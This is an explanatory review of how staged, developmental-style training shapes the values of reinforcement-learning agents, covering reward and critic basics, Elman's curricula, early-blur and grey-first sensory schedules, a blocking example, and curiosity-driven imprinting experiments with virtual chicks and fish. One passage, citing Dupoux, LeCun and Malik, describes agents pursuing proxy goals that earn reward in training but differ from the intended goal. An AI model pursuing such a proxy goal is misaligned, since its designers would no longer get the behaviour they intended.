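# How staged, developmental-style training shapes what artificial agents value

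## What it means for an agent to value something, and what can be staged

Staged training, or developmental training, means training an artificial agent in successive stages, somewhat as an animal grows up with changing eyes, needs and ability to learn. The agent's senses, rewards, tasks and capacity to learn stay fixed within a stage, and a new stage begins when any of them changes. Large AI systems already go through something like this. Developers typically train a language model first to predict text, then to imitate good answers, then to earn high scores from human raters or automatic checks. Brown and Young (2026) point out in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that some of those stages exist expressly to shape the values the system will act on, yet little theory predicts the final values from the sequence of stages.

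Most of the controlled evidence comes from much smaller agents, which learn from reward and see their world as images. In such an agent, "value" can mean the reward the designer supplies, the reward the agent predicts, or whatever the agent chooses. An experiment that measures one of these may reveal nothing about the other two.

### Reward, return and the value function

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. It isn't told which action would have been correct, so it has to try alternatives to find out (Botvinick, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications*). Training changes the agent so that it collects more reward over time.

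Take a corridor of three squares in a row, with an exit at the right-hand end. On each move the agent steps left or right. Stepping out through the exit from square 3 brings a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one attempt at the task); every other move brings 0. The *return* is the total reward from some moment onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

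Here $r_0$ is the reward for the next move, $r_1$ is the reward for the move after it, and $\gamma$ is the discount, a number below 1. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the agent always steps right. Its return from square 3 is 1. From square 2, the reward is one move further away, so the return is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and from square 1 it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and a *value function* gives the return to expect from each situation under a particular policy. The three numbers above are for the policy "always step right". If the agent instead tosses a coin at every move (and stays put when it bumps into the left wall), the values of squares 1, 2 and 3 fall to about 0.43, 0.52 and 0.74, even though the reward is the same. A square's value therefore depends on what the agent will do next as well as on the reward the designer sets.

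In practice, a part of the agent called the *critic* learns to estimate these numbers from experience, correcting each estimate with the one that follows. Suppose every estimate starts at 0, each correction moves an estimate halfway towards its target, and the agent always steps right. On the first walk, only the estimate for square 3 changes. Its target is the exit reward of 1, so it rises to 0.5. On the second walk, the target for square 2 is 0.9 times square 3's estimate, or 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so square 2's estimate rises to 0.225. Square 1's estimate first rises on the third walk. The gap between estimate and target is the *reward-prediction error*, and Botvinick and colleagues trace its use with neural networks back to TD-Gammon, a program from the early 1990s that learned backgammon by playing against itself.

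A common algorithm for training the policy and the critic together is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. The agent first acts with its current policy, for 256 moves in Brown and Young's experiments. For each move, the algorithm compares what followed with what the critic had predicted. The difference is the move's *advantage*, which is positive if things went better than predicted. Training makes moves with a positive advantage more probable and moves with a negative one less probable. But the results of a short run are partly luck, and a big change based on them can ruin a policy that worked, so PPO removes the incentive to shift any probability far in one update. With a clip range of 0.2, the setting in these experiments, raising a move's probability from 0.50 brings no further gain once it reaches 0.60. Meanwhile, the algorithm adjusts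 the critic's estimates towards the returns that the agent's experience supports, and a small bonus for randomness keeps the policy trying different moves. After ten passes over the 256 moves, the algorithm discards them and collects new ones.

### Three senses of "value", and how they come apart

Brown and Young trained their agents in mazes of 8 × 8 squares. Each maze held a goal object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching it earned a reward of +1 and ended the episode, while every other move incurred a penalty of 0.1. An episode also ended after 200 moves if the agent hadn't reached the goal. These rewards and penalties are value in the first sense, the reward supplied.

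The second sense of "value" is the return the critic predicts. The discount in these mazes was 0.95, so an accurate critic would output about 0.71 (−0.1 − 0.095 + 0.9025) for an agent three moves from the cross and heading straight for it, and about −2 for an agent that was going to wander until time ran out.

To measure the third sense, revealed preference, Brown and Young put two objects in a maze, let the agent move freely with no further training, and recorded which object it reached first. They ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that no agent had seen in training. An agent that has only ever seen one goal at a time might hesitate or choose at random, so the counts might not reflect preferences. To check, they gave each object a single score per agent, like a chess rating, and tested whether the scores could predict choices not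 used to fit them. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice for 89.73% of the pairs.

Suppose an agent trained only on the red cross is placed in a maze with a blue cross and a red ring. The training reward was for red crosses, so it doesn't rank either object above the other. The critic outputs a single number for the whole picture. That number may well be high, because the picture resembles many that ended in reward, but it can't be used to tell which object is responsible. If the agent then walks to the blue cross in 80 mazes out of 100, it has a clear preference in the third sense, none in the first, and only an ambiguous one in the second.

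Comparing the critic's outputs for two pictures, one with only the ring and one with only the cross, might sharpen the second sense but would not settle what the agent prefers. In a PPO agent, the critic helps train the policy but does not choose actions, so a researcher could delete it after training without changing the agent's routes. Prediction and choice are much more closely linked in agents such as the Deep Q Network that learned Atari games in 2013, which choose whichever action has the highest estimate. Choices are also imperfect evidence of preference, because an agent that goes to crosses more often than to rings may simply have a network that detects crosses better. Counting arrivals does not distinguish this from a preference for crosses.

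### From pixels to a value estimate

A table of three numbers would serve as a critic for the corridor. A maze picture of 128 × 128 pixels in three colour channels contains 49,152 numbers, and the agent will hardly ever see the same picture twice, so the critic has to generalise across similar pictures. Brown and Young used a standard convolutional network for this. Its first layer slides 32 filters, each 8 × 8 pixels, across the picture in steps of 4 pixels. At each position, the network multiplies the pixels by the filter's weights, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. A filter might therefore respond strongly to a red patch or a slanting edge and not at all to blank floor. Two more layers of 64 filters do the same to the previous layer's output, so they can respond to combinations, such as two strokes that cross.

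This leaves 9,216 numbers, which another layer condenses to 512. The value estimate is a weighted sum of those 512 numbers plus a constant. The policy is four other weighted sums of the same 512, one for each direction, which the network turns into probabilities. All 4.8 million weights start out random. The value representation, in the sense of predicted return, is whatever links the sight of a red cross to a high predicted return. It lies in what the 512 numbers have come to respond to and in the weight the critic gives each one.

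This arrangement doesn't determine which feature of the goal a network learns to respond to. If the goal in training is always a red cross and the maze contains no other object, one network may come to respond to redness, another to crossed strokes, and a third to anything that is not wall, floor, or the agent itself. All three walk to the goal and earn the same reward, and their critics may even give the same value estimates for every training image. The networks behave differently only out of distribution (in situations unlike those in training), such as when a blue cross and a red ring appear side by side.

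Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, gave a miniature of the same problem. A network has to sort strings of six digits into two classes, and has these six examples to learn from:

| String | Class | Second half mirrors the first? | Even number of 1s? | Fifth digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101101 | 1 | yes | yes | 0 |
| 000000 | 1 | yes | yes | 0 |
| 001100 | 1 | yes | yes | 0 |
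| 010110 | 0 | no | no | 1 |
| 111011 | 0 | no | no | 1 |
| 000111 | 0 | no | no | 1 |

Three rules fit all six examples, so a perfect score on them doesn't show which rule a network has learned. Given the new string 011101, a network that had learned the mirror rule would answer 0, while one that counted 1s or looked at the fifth digit would answer 1. (Elman's text groups the fifth-digit rule with the mirror rule here, which looks like a slip, because by his own definitions it agrees with the counting rule.)

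What an agent ends up valuing depends partly on the seed, which sets the random starting weights, and partly on the architecture and the order in which the data arrive. As an example of the effect of architecture, shape tended to govern generalisation more than colour did in Brown and Young's convolutional networks. The cross was the most influential feature, and black, which is also the colour of the walls, was the least. Brown and Young trained each agent from a single seed, so their data do not directly show how far two otherwise identical runs would differ. The order of the data matters because gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, changes the weights in small steps from their current values, so what a network learns first is the starting point for everything later. A training schedule can therefore influence what the agent ends up valuing by setting that order.

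### Four things a schedule can change

Staging an agent's senses is the most literal borrowing from biology. Young infants see only near objects sharply. Elman relays a suggestion by the psychologists Gerald Turkewitz and Patricia Kenny that this helps infants learn the relative sizes of things, because they don't have to allow for distance while everything in focus is close. They could then use that knowledge to learn how distance changes apparent size. The equivalent for an image-based agent is to train it on blurred pictures first and sharpen them later.

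A designer can instead keep the pictures the same and change the reward. In Brown and Young's two-stage runs, the agent might spend 3 million moves in mazes where a diamond gave a reward of +1, then another 3 million in mazes where a cross gave that reward. The mazes, the available moves and the network stayed the same. A more drastic change is to train the agent first on *intrinsic reward*, a number computed from its own learning or experience (surprise at what it sees, for instance), and only later reward it for succeeding at a task.

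The classic schedule for staging tasks is Elman's. He trained a network to read sentences from a small artificial language one word at a time and predict the next word. Some sentences were simple ("cats chase dogs"), while others had nested relative clauses, so a verb might have to agree with a noun many words back. The network never mastered the language when it was trained on the full mixture from the start. Elman then split the training into five phases. The first had 10,000 simple sentences, and each later phase replaced another 2,500 of them with complex ones, until the last had only complex sentences. The network went through each set five times. Trained this way, it mastered the language and also handled new sentences well, with an average cosine of 0.852 between its predictions and the true word probabilities, where 1 would be a perfect match.

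The last item on the list is the capacity to learn, which covers the agent's memory, the number of weights that training can change and the size of each change. In another experiment, Elman gave the network the full mixture of sentences from the start but wiped its memory of earlier words after every third or fourth word. In later phases he wiped it every 4–5 words, then every 5–6, then every 6–7, and finally not at all. The first phase needed twelve passes instead of five, but the final result was as good as with the graded sentences. Elman argued that a network with a four-word memory can learn only from short sentences and fragments, and that everything else is noise. The two schedules therefore gave the network much the same usable data, which is a reason not to treat the four kinds of staging as separate causes.

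Elman also gave an example in which starting small does harm. The exclusive-or function outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If the case where both inputs are 1 is withheld until late in training, the network typically learns plain "or", which fits the other three cases, and then cannot adjust when the fourth is introduced. Biologists use the term *critical period* for a stage when lost or distorted early experience can never be fully made up. Neither of these experiments involved a reward or a choice between goals. They show that the order of training can determine which rule a network learns. Whether it can also determine what an agent pursues is a separate empirical question.

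### Where the idea comes from

The proposal dates back to 1950, when Turing suggested in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that one might program a child's mind and educate it, instead of programming an adult's. He pictured the child's brain as a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and guessed that educating it would take about as much work as educating a human child. In Elman's 1993 simulations, a learner did better when its own limits changed on a timetable. From around the end of the century, researchers in developmental robotics applied Turing's idea to physical machines. They gradually freed the machines' joints and sharpened their sensors, imitating infant development, and added internal rewards for novelty or learning progress. In 2009 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced the term "curriculum learning" for training on examples of increasing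 difficulty, and credited both Elman's work and the step-by-step "shaping" of animal behaviour. Researchers mostly studied whether staging makes a learner more capable, and gave far less attention to what the learner ends up valuing.

In the most ambitious recent statement, the March 2026 position paper *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik complain that people still do all the staging. Engineers choose the data, write the reward and decide when to switch from one kind of training to the next, and after release the model learns "essentially nothing". Children, by contrast, choose what to attend to and when to watch, act or ask. The paper proposes that a controller, "System M", take over the engineers' role. It would use signals such as prediction error and uncertainty to select the agent's inputs, adjust its rewards and switch between learning by observation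 and learning by action. The controller itself would stay fixed during the agent's life, after being tuned by an outer search over perhaps millions of simulated lives. Nobody has built this. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik call it a tentative blueprint, report no experiments with it, and think fully autonomous learners of broad scope are probably decades away. They also warn that an agent running on internal signals might go wrong in the way animals do. Animals evolved to reproduce, but day to day they follow stand-ins such as play and exploration, which sometimes lead to addiction or self-harm. An artificial agent might similarly pursue a *proxy goal*, one that earns high reward in training but differs from the intended goal elsewhere. Researchers could no longer write down such an agent's training schedule in advance and vary it, as they do in nearly all existing experiments to test the schedule's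 effects.

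## Restricting what the agent senses early in training

An observation schedule changes only what reaches the agent's network; the world, the task and the reward stay the same. The simulator draws the full picture at every move, then a filter removes much of it in the early stages and nothing in the last one before passing it to the network.

### How an observation schedule works

Blur, the most common filter, replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbourhood. In a long row of pixels with fine stripes, 9 0 9 0 9 0, averaging each pixel with its two neighbours gives alternating 6s and 3s, so the contrast falls from 9 to 3. A broad edge, 0 0 0 9 9 9, becomes 0 0 3 6 9 9, which is softer but still runs from 0 to 9. Blur therefore weakens fine texture much more than large outlines. A colour filter mixes the red, green and blue channels into one grey value and copies it into all three.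 A mask sets some inputs to zero, which can narrow the agent's view to a small window or shut off a whole sense.

None of these filters changes the size of the observation, so the designer doesn't have to rebuild the network when the picture improves.

Designers also have to decide when each stage ends. The simplest rule is to sharpen the picture after a fixed number of moves, such as a million. The alternative is to sharpen it once the agent performs well enough, such as by reaching the goal in 90% of episodes. A performance rule stops slow learners from moving on too soon, but different agents then spend different amounts of training in each stage, which makes them harder to compare. Some designers reduce the blur a little at a time, which is in effect a long series of very short stages.

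If a mask holds an input at zero early in training, the weights on that input keep their random starting values, because gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the input that passes through it. When the mask is removed, those weights feed noise into units that have already learned something useful. This affects convolutional layers less, because a filter that learned to detect edges inside the visible window can immediately detect them outside it. The layers after them usually have separate weights for each position and must learn the new region from scratch.

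Grey pictures cause a subtler version of the same problem. The red, green and blue channels of a grey picture are identical, so training changes a filter's weights for the three channels by equal amounts. The differences between those weights stay as they were at random initialisation, and the network's first response to real colour depends on those differences.

### Early blur and poor colour in image networks

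Most of the evidence on such schedules comes from networks that learn to recognise images. The idea comes from newborns, who see blurred, washed-out images, and from people who skip this phase. Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues, in *From Degraded Inputs to Robust Sensory Cognition*, draw on children who were born blind and gained sight later, when their eyes gave them much sharper images than a newborn's. Many of their visual abilities are fine, but they have trouble generalising and combining information across a large area. These children also missed years of sight, so their difficulties alone can't show that the lack of early blur is the cause. In simulations, researchers can change the input and nothing else. Networks without the early degraded phase developed similar deficits, while networks trained on an infant-like sequence generalised better.

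The most detailed schedule comes from *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, which draws on decades of infant research to set how sharpness, colour and contrast sensitivity (how faint a difference in brightness a viewer can detect) change during training. The schedule is meant to reduce image networks' reliance on texture, a known weakness. For example, an ordinary network tends to classify a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as an elephant. Networks trained on this schedule relied more on shape, recognised abstract shapes better, and coped better with degraded pictures and with adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to fool a network.

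*Gradual sensory maturation promotes abstract representation learning* reports that, in network simulations and experiments on human observers, gradual maturation also reduced reliance on superficial cues that happen to accompany the right answer. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied grey-to-colour and blur-to-sharp schedules to networks that learn from unlabelled videos of objects. The longer 2025 paper of the same name argues that standard training leaves out the structure and continuity of natural visual experience, and links this to models' trouble with corrupted or partly hidden objects.

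Early input may also affect how a network's units specialize. MIT's *Study: Babies’ poor vision may help organize visual brain pathways* describes models trained on video made to resemble an infant's view. The units most responsive to fast change developed spatial tuning like that of the brain's magnocellular pathway, which carries quick but coarse information. MIT presents this as a proof of principle and does not rule out that the pathways are innate.

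All of this work measures recognition or the tuning of internal units, not value in any of the three senses. The networks receive no reward, predict no return and never choose between goals. The results matter for value only indirectly. An agent's critic and policy get their inputs from similar layers, so if early blur changes which features those layers detect, it changes the information the critic and policy receive. This may not be an improvement, since early blur can also do lasting damage.

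### Agents with a sensory timetable

Researchers have applied sensory development to agents that act. ICDL's *Conference Program* (2025), from an international meeting on development and learning, lists *Emulating Perceptual Development in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Emir Arditi, Yukie Nagai, Emre Ugur, Minoru Asada and Erhan Oztop, and a talk on MIMo, a simulated infant whose body and senses develop. Task scores alone can't show whether such development affects values, because a schedule can make an agent learn faster or score higher without changing its preferences.

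For a full timetable, the clearest example is a simulated nursery. Pothula, Mondol and colleagues (2020), in *SEDRo*, describe an environment that takes an artificial infant from the womb to the age of twelve months:

| Period | Vision | Body |
|---|---|---|
| In the womb | none | movements such as sucking a thumb or turning over |
| First three months | near-sighted | too weak to crawl or stand |
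| Later in the first year | clearer | muscle force rises steadily, enough in the end for walking |

The infant has 2,110 touch sensors, packed most densely on the face, lips and hands, and 53 motors. Each eye supplies a sharp central image 8 degrees wide and a coarser one 100 degrees wide, and the agent controls where the eyes point. Pothula and colleagues justify the restrictions on practical grounds, comparing a newborn brain's situation to facing a panel of a million unlabelled lights and a million unlabelled buttons, where it is easier to master a small part before the rest switches on. Near-sightedness and immobility also keep much of the visual input still.

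The SEDRo environment supplies no reward. When the simulated infant eats, the environment outputs the amount of food in its stomach, and the agent itself has to assign that amount a positive or negative value. The tests come from developmental psychology. In one, a rod moves behind a box with only its two ends showing. Infants over four months old take it for a single rod and are surprised to see two, while those under three months take it for two rods from the start. Researchers infer this from the infants' gaze, and the simulated version uses the agent's gaze in the same way.

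Although an agent chooses where to look, looking longer at something surprising is weak evidence that it wants it. The whole timetable is also hard to use for studying values because eyesight and strength change together and a caregiver character introduces objects along the way. If an infant raised in SEDRo came to prefer one toy to another, a researcher would have to rerun its training with only the eyesight changed to find out whether eyesight was the cause.

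### Why the agent might come to value what it sensed first

There is a simple argument that early features should get a head start. Suppose a critic estimates value from two features only:

$$V = w_{\text{shape}}\, s + w_{\text{colour}}\, c$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the picture contains a cross, $c$ is 1 if it contains something red, and each is 0 otherwise. The goal in training is always a red cross, and the return is always 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. Both weights start at 0. Each correction changes the weight of every feature present by the same amount, which is proportional to the prediction error.

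With colour visible from the start, the two weights rise together and stop at 0.5 each, because they then sum to 1 and no error remains. If training begins in grey instead, the colour feature is always 0, so only the shape weight can change, and it rises to 1. When colour switches on, the estimate for a red cross is already correct, so there is no error to learn from and the colour weight stays at 0 however long training continues.

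| Training | Shape weight | Colour weight | Value of a blue cross | Value of a red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour from the start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Grey first, then colour | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both critics end up giving a red cross the same value, but the early grey stage has kept colour from acquiring any value. Psychologists call this effect blocking. Leon Kamin demonstrated it in the 1960s with rats that had learned to expect a shock after a noise. When he later added a light to the noise, the rats learned little about the light.

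Real agents are more complicated than this example. If the colour weight started at 0.2, the estimate would jump to 1.2 when colour appeared, and the corrections would take 0.1 off each weight. Shape would still have a large advantage, at 0.9 to colour's 0.1. A more serious problem is that the prediction error in a maze rarely falls to zero, because the return depends on the route and on luck. If colour makes a distant goal easier to spot, it can reduce the remaining error, and the critic will start to use it. A deep network can also change its features during the second stage, whereas the features in this example are fixed. The example covers only the critic. The policy might go through a similar process, because an agent that already walks straight to the goal gets little further reinforcement for noticing colour, but that would need its own test.

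The direction of the effect should also depend on the filter. Grey pictures favour shape, but blur might favour colour in mazes like Brown and Young's, where an object is at most about 16 pixels across. Heavy blur makes a cross and a ring look alike, while red and blue objects still look different. So the finding that infant-like vision makes image networks rely on shape may not carry over to an agent whose goals are small, simple objects. A designer who copied the training schedule could produce an agent that cares mainly about colour.

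### The navigation agents and the pink wall

The closest evidence from agents trained with a reward concerns how often they met a landmark. In *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Borisyuk (2024) trained PPO agents to reach an invisible target at the end of a corridor. An agent could enter the corridor by a long route or, in some episodes, through a shortcut in the middle of a wall. A pink panel filled the gap when the shortcut was closed, and the rest of the maze was white. The agent saw the distance and colour of the walls along 12 lines of sight, and earned a reward of 1 if it reached the target within 200 moves.

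For each agent, the shortcut had a probability $p$, from 0.1 to 0.8, of being open in any episode. Because $p$ never changed during a run, this was not staged training, but Liu and Borisyuk tested frozen copies of every agent at 36 points in training to see when each representation formed. Opening the shortcut also removed the landmark panel, so agents with a high $p$ practiced the shortcut more and saw the panel less often.

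They looked for a representation of the landmark in the last layer that the critic and the policy share, which has 64 units and some memory of earlier moves. For each unit, they made two maps of its average activity across the maze, one from 50 episodes with the shortcut closed and one from 50 with it open, and scored the difference between them. The maps looked clearly different when the score was above about 20.

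At first the landmark scores fell, especially in agents with $p$ above 0.1, while the units became tuned to the agent's position. Low-$p$ agents saw the panel most often and their scores fell least, so they had the better landmark representations early in training. High-$p$ agents learned to use the shortcut sooner, and their landmark scores later overtook the others. By the end of training, agents with $p$ of 0.3 or more took an open shortcut nearly every time, and those with $p$ of 0.1 about half the time. Liu and Borisyuk conclude that using a cue to plan a route builds a stronger representation of it than seeing it often does, although the early scores alone would have suggested the opposite.

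This doesn't fit well with the simple idea that agents value whatever they learn first. Position tuning appeared early and stayed, but the units most clearly tuned to the target's corner were most common at the start and became rarer as the agents learned their routes. Units tuned to the entrance of the long way round became more common. An early feature could still decline once another was more useful. In the blocking example, the early feature never stops being useful, so the two results are compatible, but real tasks will often resemble the maze more closely.

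The landmark scores also don't measure what the critic valued, because a unit in the shared layer can respond strongly to the panel even if the critic gives it almost no weight. Liu and Borisyuk suggest switching units off to see which ones matter for behaviour, and moving trained agents to other mazes where they need landmarks. Neither test would show a preference between goals, since there was only ever one target.

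To test whether early senses shape later values, one could train one group of agents in grey and then in colour, train another in colour throughout, and let both groups choose freely between a blue cross and a red ring. Neither the image studies nor Liu and Borisyuk ran such a test, so the link is still only a prediction from the learning rule.

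## Preferences that form from early exposure without any reward

In filial imprinting, a newly hatched chick or duckling learns what its parent looks like and comes to stay close to it. The bird needs no reward for this, and if there is no hen around, it will attach itself to a plastic cylinder or a shape on a screen. Imprinting researchers control everything a young animal sees, then let it choose freely between two things, a kind of test that the studies of early blur and colour lacked. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University has run the same test on artificial agents raised in virtual copies of the animals' surroundings.

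These agents get no reward for approaching any particular thing, but they do get an intrinsic reward for being surprised by what they see. The experiments therefore test whether exposure plus a general drive can produce a lasting preference for something specific.

### Imprinting in chicks

In *Filial Imprinting*, McCabe (2026) reviews research on domestic chicks, which imprint during a sensitive period in the first days after hatching. Thyroid hormones help control this period, but extra doses can't keep it open beyond about ten days. Researchers usually report a preference score, the percentage of a chick's approach activity that goes to the familiar object when a novel one is also present. A score of 50 means no preference, and a score near 100 means strong imprinting.

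Chicks can score about the same on a preference test but differ in how firmly they hold the preference. Fifteen minutes with a rotating, lit-up box produces a preference that lasts at least two days, and an hour produces about the same score. But if the chick then spends time with a different object, its preference for the box holds up better if the first exposure lasted an hour.

Chicks also go through a phase of seeking novelty. *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* (Lemaire, Rucco and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier observations by the biologist Patrick Bateson and a colleague that chicks favoured novel objects 15 and 30 minutes after first exposure, but not after an hour. Bateson proposed that a slightly different object is often the same hen seen from another angle, so exploring it helps the chick build a complete picture of her.

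### Raising an agent in a copy of the chamber

The virtual experiments copy a chick study that Wood published in 2013. The chicks hatched in darkness and went into chambers with two display walls, where the only object they ever saw was a virtual one that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. Each chick saw one of two possible objects from either the front or the side, which made four rearing conditions. The choice tests began after a week, once the imprinting period had closed.

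In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) rebuilt these chambers in a video game engine. Their agent has a simple body and a camera on its head that produces 96 × 96 pixel images. On each step it can move forwards or backwards, turn, or stay put. It goes through 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, starting each episode at a random spot in the chamber.

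The agents that imprinted most often learned through a *curiosity module*, a pair of small networks that try to predict what the camera will show. Lee, Wood and Wood (2021), in *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, describe its workings in most detail. An encoder $\phi$ first condenses the picture $s_t$ into a short list of numbers, $x_t = \phi(s_t)$. The agent takes an action $a_t$, sees the next picture, and encodes that too. A *forward model* $f$ predicts the new encoding from the old one and the action, and the intrinsic reward is proportional to its error:

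$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t), \qquad r_t = \eta\,\lVert \hat{x}_{t+1} - x_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

Suppose the encoding has only two numbers, the forward model predicts (0.5, 0.2), and the next camera image is encoded as (0.9, −0.1). The squared error is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. With $\eta$ at 0.1, the value Lee and colleagues used in their main experiments, the reward is 0.025. If the agent faces a blank wall and the prediction is off by 0.1 on only one number, the reward is 0.001.

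Some researchers define the reward as the improbability of what happened. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2025), a study of virtual zebrafish, the reward is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forward model assigned to the new encoding. If the model's uncertainty is a bell curve of fixed width, this equals the squared prediction error, apart from a scale factor and an added constant.

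An encoder trained only to reduce the forward model's prediction error could do so by giving every picture the same numbers. An *inverse model* prevents this because it is trained to identify the agent's action from the encodings before and after it, so the encodings must retain whatever reveals the agent's own movement. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two models' errors, with a weight of 0.8 on the inverse model and 0.2 on the forward model.

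McGraw, Lee and Wood (2023) argue in *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines* that this arrangement makes the agent seek surprises it has some control over. The encoder probably has to represent a companion, even though the agent doesn't control the companion's movements and so might seem to have a reason to ignore it. In an empty white room, a companion is one of the few things that shift across the picture when the agent turns.

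PPO then trains the agent as it would with a reward for reaching a goal, except that the critic learns to predict future surprise. After the last episode, the researchers freeze all the weights to imitate the end of the sensitive period. The agent gets no more rewards and can't learn from the test, so the time it spends near each object measures its revealed preference.

### Chicks and their virtual twins

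The first test in the chick experiment put the familiar object on one wall and left the other wall blank. Pak and colleagues tested two other intrinsic rewards alongside the curiosity module. *Random Network Distillation* rewards the agent for pictures where it fails to predict the output of a fixed, random network, and *Contrastive Curiosity* rewards it for pictures whose encodings are far from those of earlier pictures. For each combination of algorithm and rearing condition, the researchers raised 26 agents with different random starting weights.

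| Group | Number | Average time near the object | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicks | 23 | 88% | 7% |
| Agents, curiosity module | 104 | 67% | 15% |
| Agents, Random Network Distillation | 104 | 59% | 16% |
| Agents, Contrastive Curiosity | 104 | 50% | 15% |
| All agents | 312 | 59% | 17% |

Every chick imprinted, with individual figures from 72% to 97%, but only 37% of the agents did. The Contrastive Curiosity agents averaged 50%, but some must have favoured the object and others the blank wall, because their figures had a 15-point spread and each was uncertain by only about 7 points.

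In the harder second test, the familiar object appeared from 12 ranges of viewpoint, 11 of them new, alongside an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour. The unfamiliar object always appeared from the angle the animal had grown up with, so its image was usually the closer pixel-by-pixel match to what the animal remembered. Even so, 87% of the chicks recognised their object across the new views, compared with 5% of the agents. Another 21% of the agents went to the unfamiliar object. The agents seem to have learned to prefer a certain kind of picture, which led them to the right object only while the viewpoint stayed the same.

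Pak and colleagues judged the agents against a *noise band* around the chicks' average, whose width is the average distance of individual chicks from that average. They reasoned that no model can predict a chick's behavior better than other chicks' behavior does. For the first test, a standard deviation of 7 points implies a band from the low 80s to the low 90s. If the agents' average falls inside the band, the algorithm counts as an adequate model of how chicks develop. The agents fell well short on imprinting, and there was a large gap on recognition in three of the four rearing conditions.

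A weakness of the band is that it compares only averages. If three-quarters of the agents never left the object and the rest split their time evenly, the population would average 87.5% and pass, even though no single agent behaved like a typical chick. Pak and colleagues therefore also compared the spread of individual results across the 12 viewpoints. The chicks' results were close together, while the agents' results varied widely even though the agents had the same architecture and surroundings.

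The chicks' universal success was also partly due to the test, which gave them a choice between an object and a blank wall. That comparison can't distinguish attachment to a particular object from attraction to anything that moves. In the experiments by Lemaire and colleagues, chicks spent 93% to 97% of their time by the object when the other screen was empty, but 69% when a second object appeared there, even after three days of exposure. Of the 16 chicks raised with a green object, 10 preferred it, 4 had no preference and 2 preferred the unfamiliar blue one.

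Pak and colleagues doubt that poor vision explains the gap between chicks and agents, because networks like the agents' can learn to recognise objects across viewpoints from the same surroundings. They suspect the gap comes from the parts that handle memory and decisions. But the agents' own networks may not have learned to recognise objects this way. The policy has its own visual layers, which PPO trains only to seek surprise, and an agent can do that without learning that a front view and a side view show the same object.

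In a follow-up, *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, the laboratory raised chicks with one object on one background, then tested whether they recognised it on new backgrounds and from new viewpoints. All the real chicks did, but none of the artificial chicks did, whichever learning algorithm they had.

Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) compared more kinds of intrinsic reward in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*. They trained agents in a simulated fruit-fly body with 20 algorithms and no external reward, then compared the agents with the movements of real flies and with brain recordings that reveal a spontaneous decision more than ten seconds ahead. One algorithm, which rewards an agent for developing skills that are easy to tell apart, reproduced the way the two halves of a fly's brain jointly encode its next movements. The study is about how animals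 explore, and it doesn't show which of the 20 drives would make an agent become attached to something.

### Companions and shoals

The fish study gave a much stronger result. In the original animal experiment, zebrafish raised for several months with companions of one pigment type later preferred that type, whatever their own colour. McGraw and colleagues raised four blue and four orange virtual fish in separate groups, with the curiosity module as their only source of reward. Each fish then had 1,000 trials alone in a tank with a shoal of the familiar colour on one side and a shoal of the unfamiliar colour on the other. Both shoals swam in place with identical motions, so they differed only in colour.

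On average, the fish spent 85.9% of their time with the familiar colour. Five were above 90%, and the other three were between 55% and 63%. These figures don't quite fit together, because even if the five had never left the familiar shoal, the average would be about 85%. When McGraw and colleagues put all eight into one tank, the fish sorted themselves by colour.

A thousand trials per fish are enough to show that each of the eight had a stable preference, even if it was weak, but they are much weaker evidence of how often this kind of rearing works. Fish of the same colour also grew up together and supplied one another's experience, so there were only two independent groups. McGraw and colleagues call the split between strong and weak preferences "personality differences" and attribute it to the random starting weights and each fish's own history.

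A 2021 study by Lee and colleagues gives better evidence that the companions caused the preference. They raised ten bird-like agents with companions in a fenced field, with grass, trees and mountains in view, and ten others without companions. They then tested the agents by dividing the average distance from each agent to its nearest neighbour by the distance expected if the agents were scattered at random, so 1 means random scatter and a value near 0 means a tight cluster. The agents raised with companions scored 0.40, while those raised without them scored 1.19 and largely ignored one another.

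Lee and colleagues also tried networks with 2, 4 or 15 layers and cameras of different resolution, and all of them produced grouping. Grouping disappeared only when they cut the strength of the curiosity reward to 0.01, so they concluded that curiosity plays a key role. But every movement in this study carried a small penalty, 0.001 for a step forwards, and the weakest curiosity reward may often have been too small to offset it. The agents may therefore have failed to group because they learned to save energy by standing still.

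Their last experiment is the closest to classic imprinting. Each agent grew up alone with one randomly moving object, then chose between that object and another that differed in either colour or shape. The agents spent more than half their time with the familiar object in every comparison. A general attraction to objects can't explain this preference, though it could have explained the result of the blank-wall test. A later workshop paper by Lee, Wood and Wood, *Imprinting in autonomous artificial agents using deep reinforcement learning*, uses agents that grew up together and presents the same combination of curiosity and reinforcement learning as a model of imprinting on parents and siblings.

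### How a reward for surprise leads to a preference for the familiar

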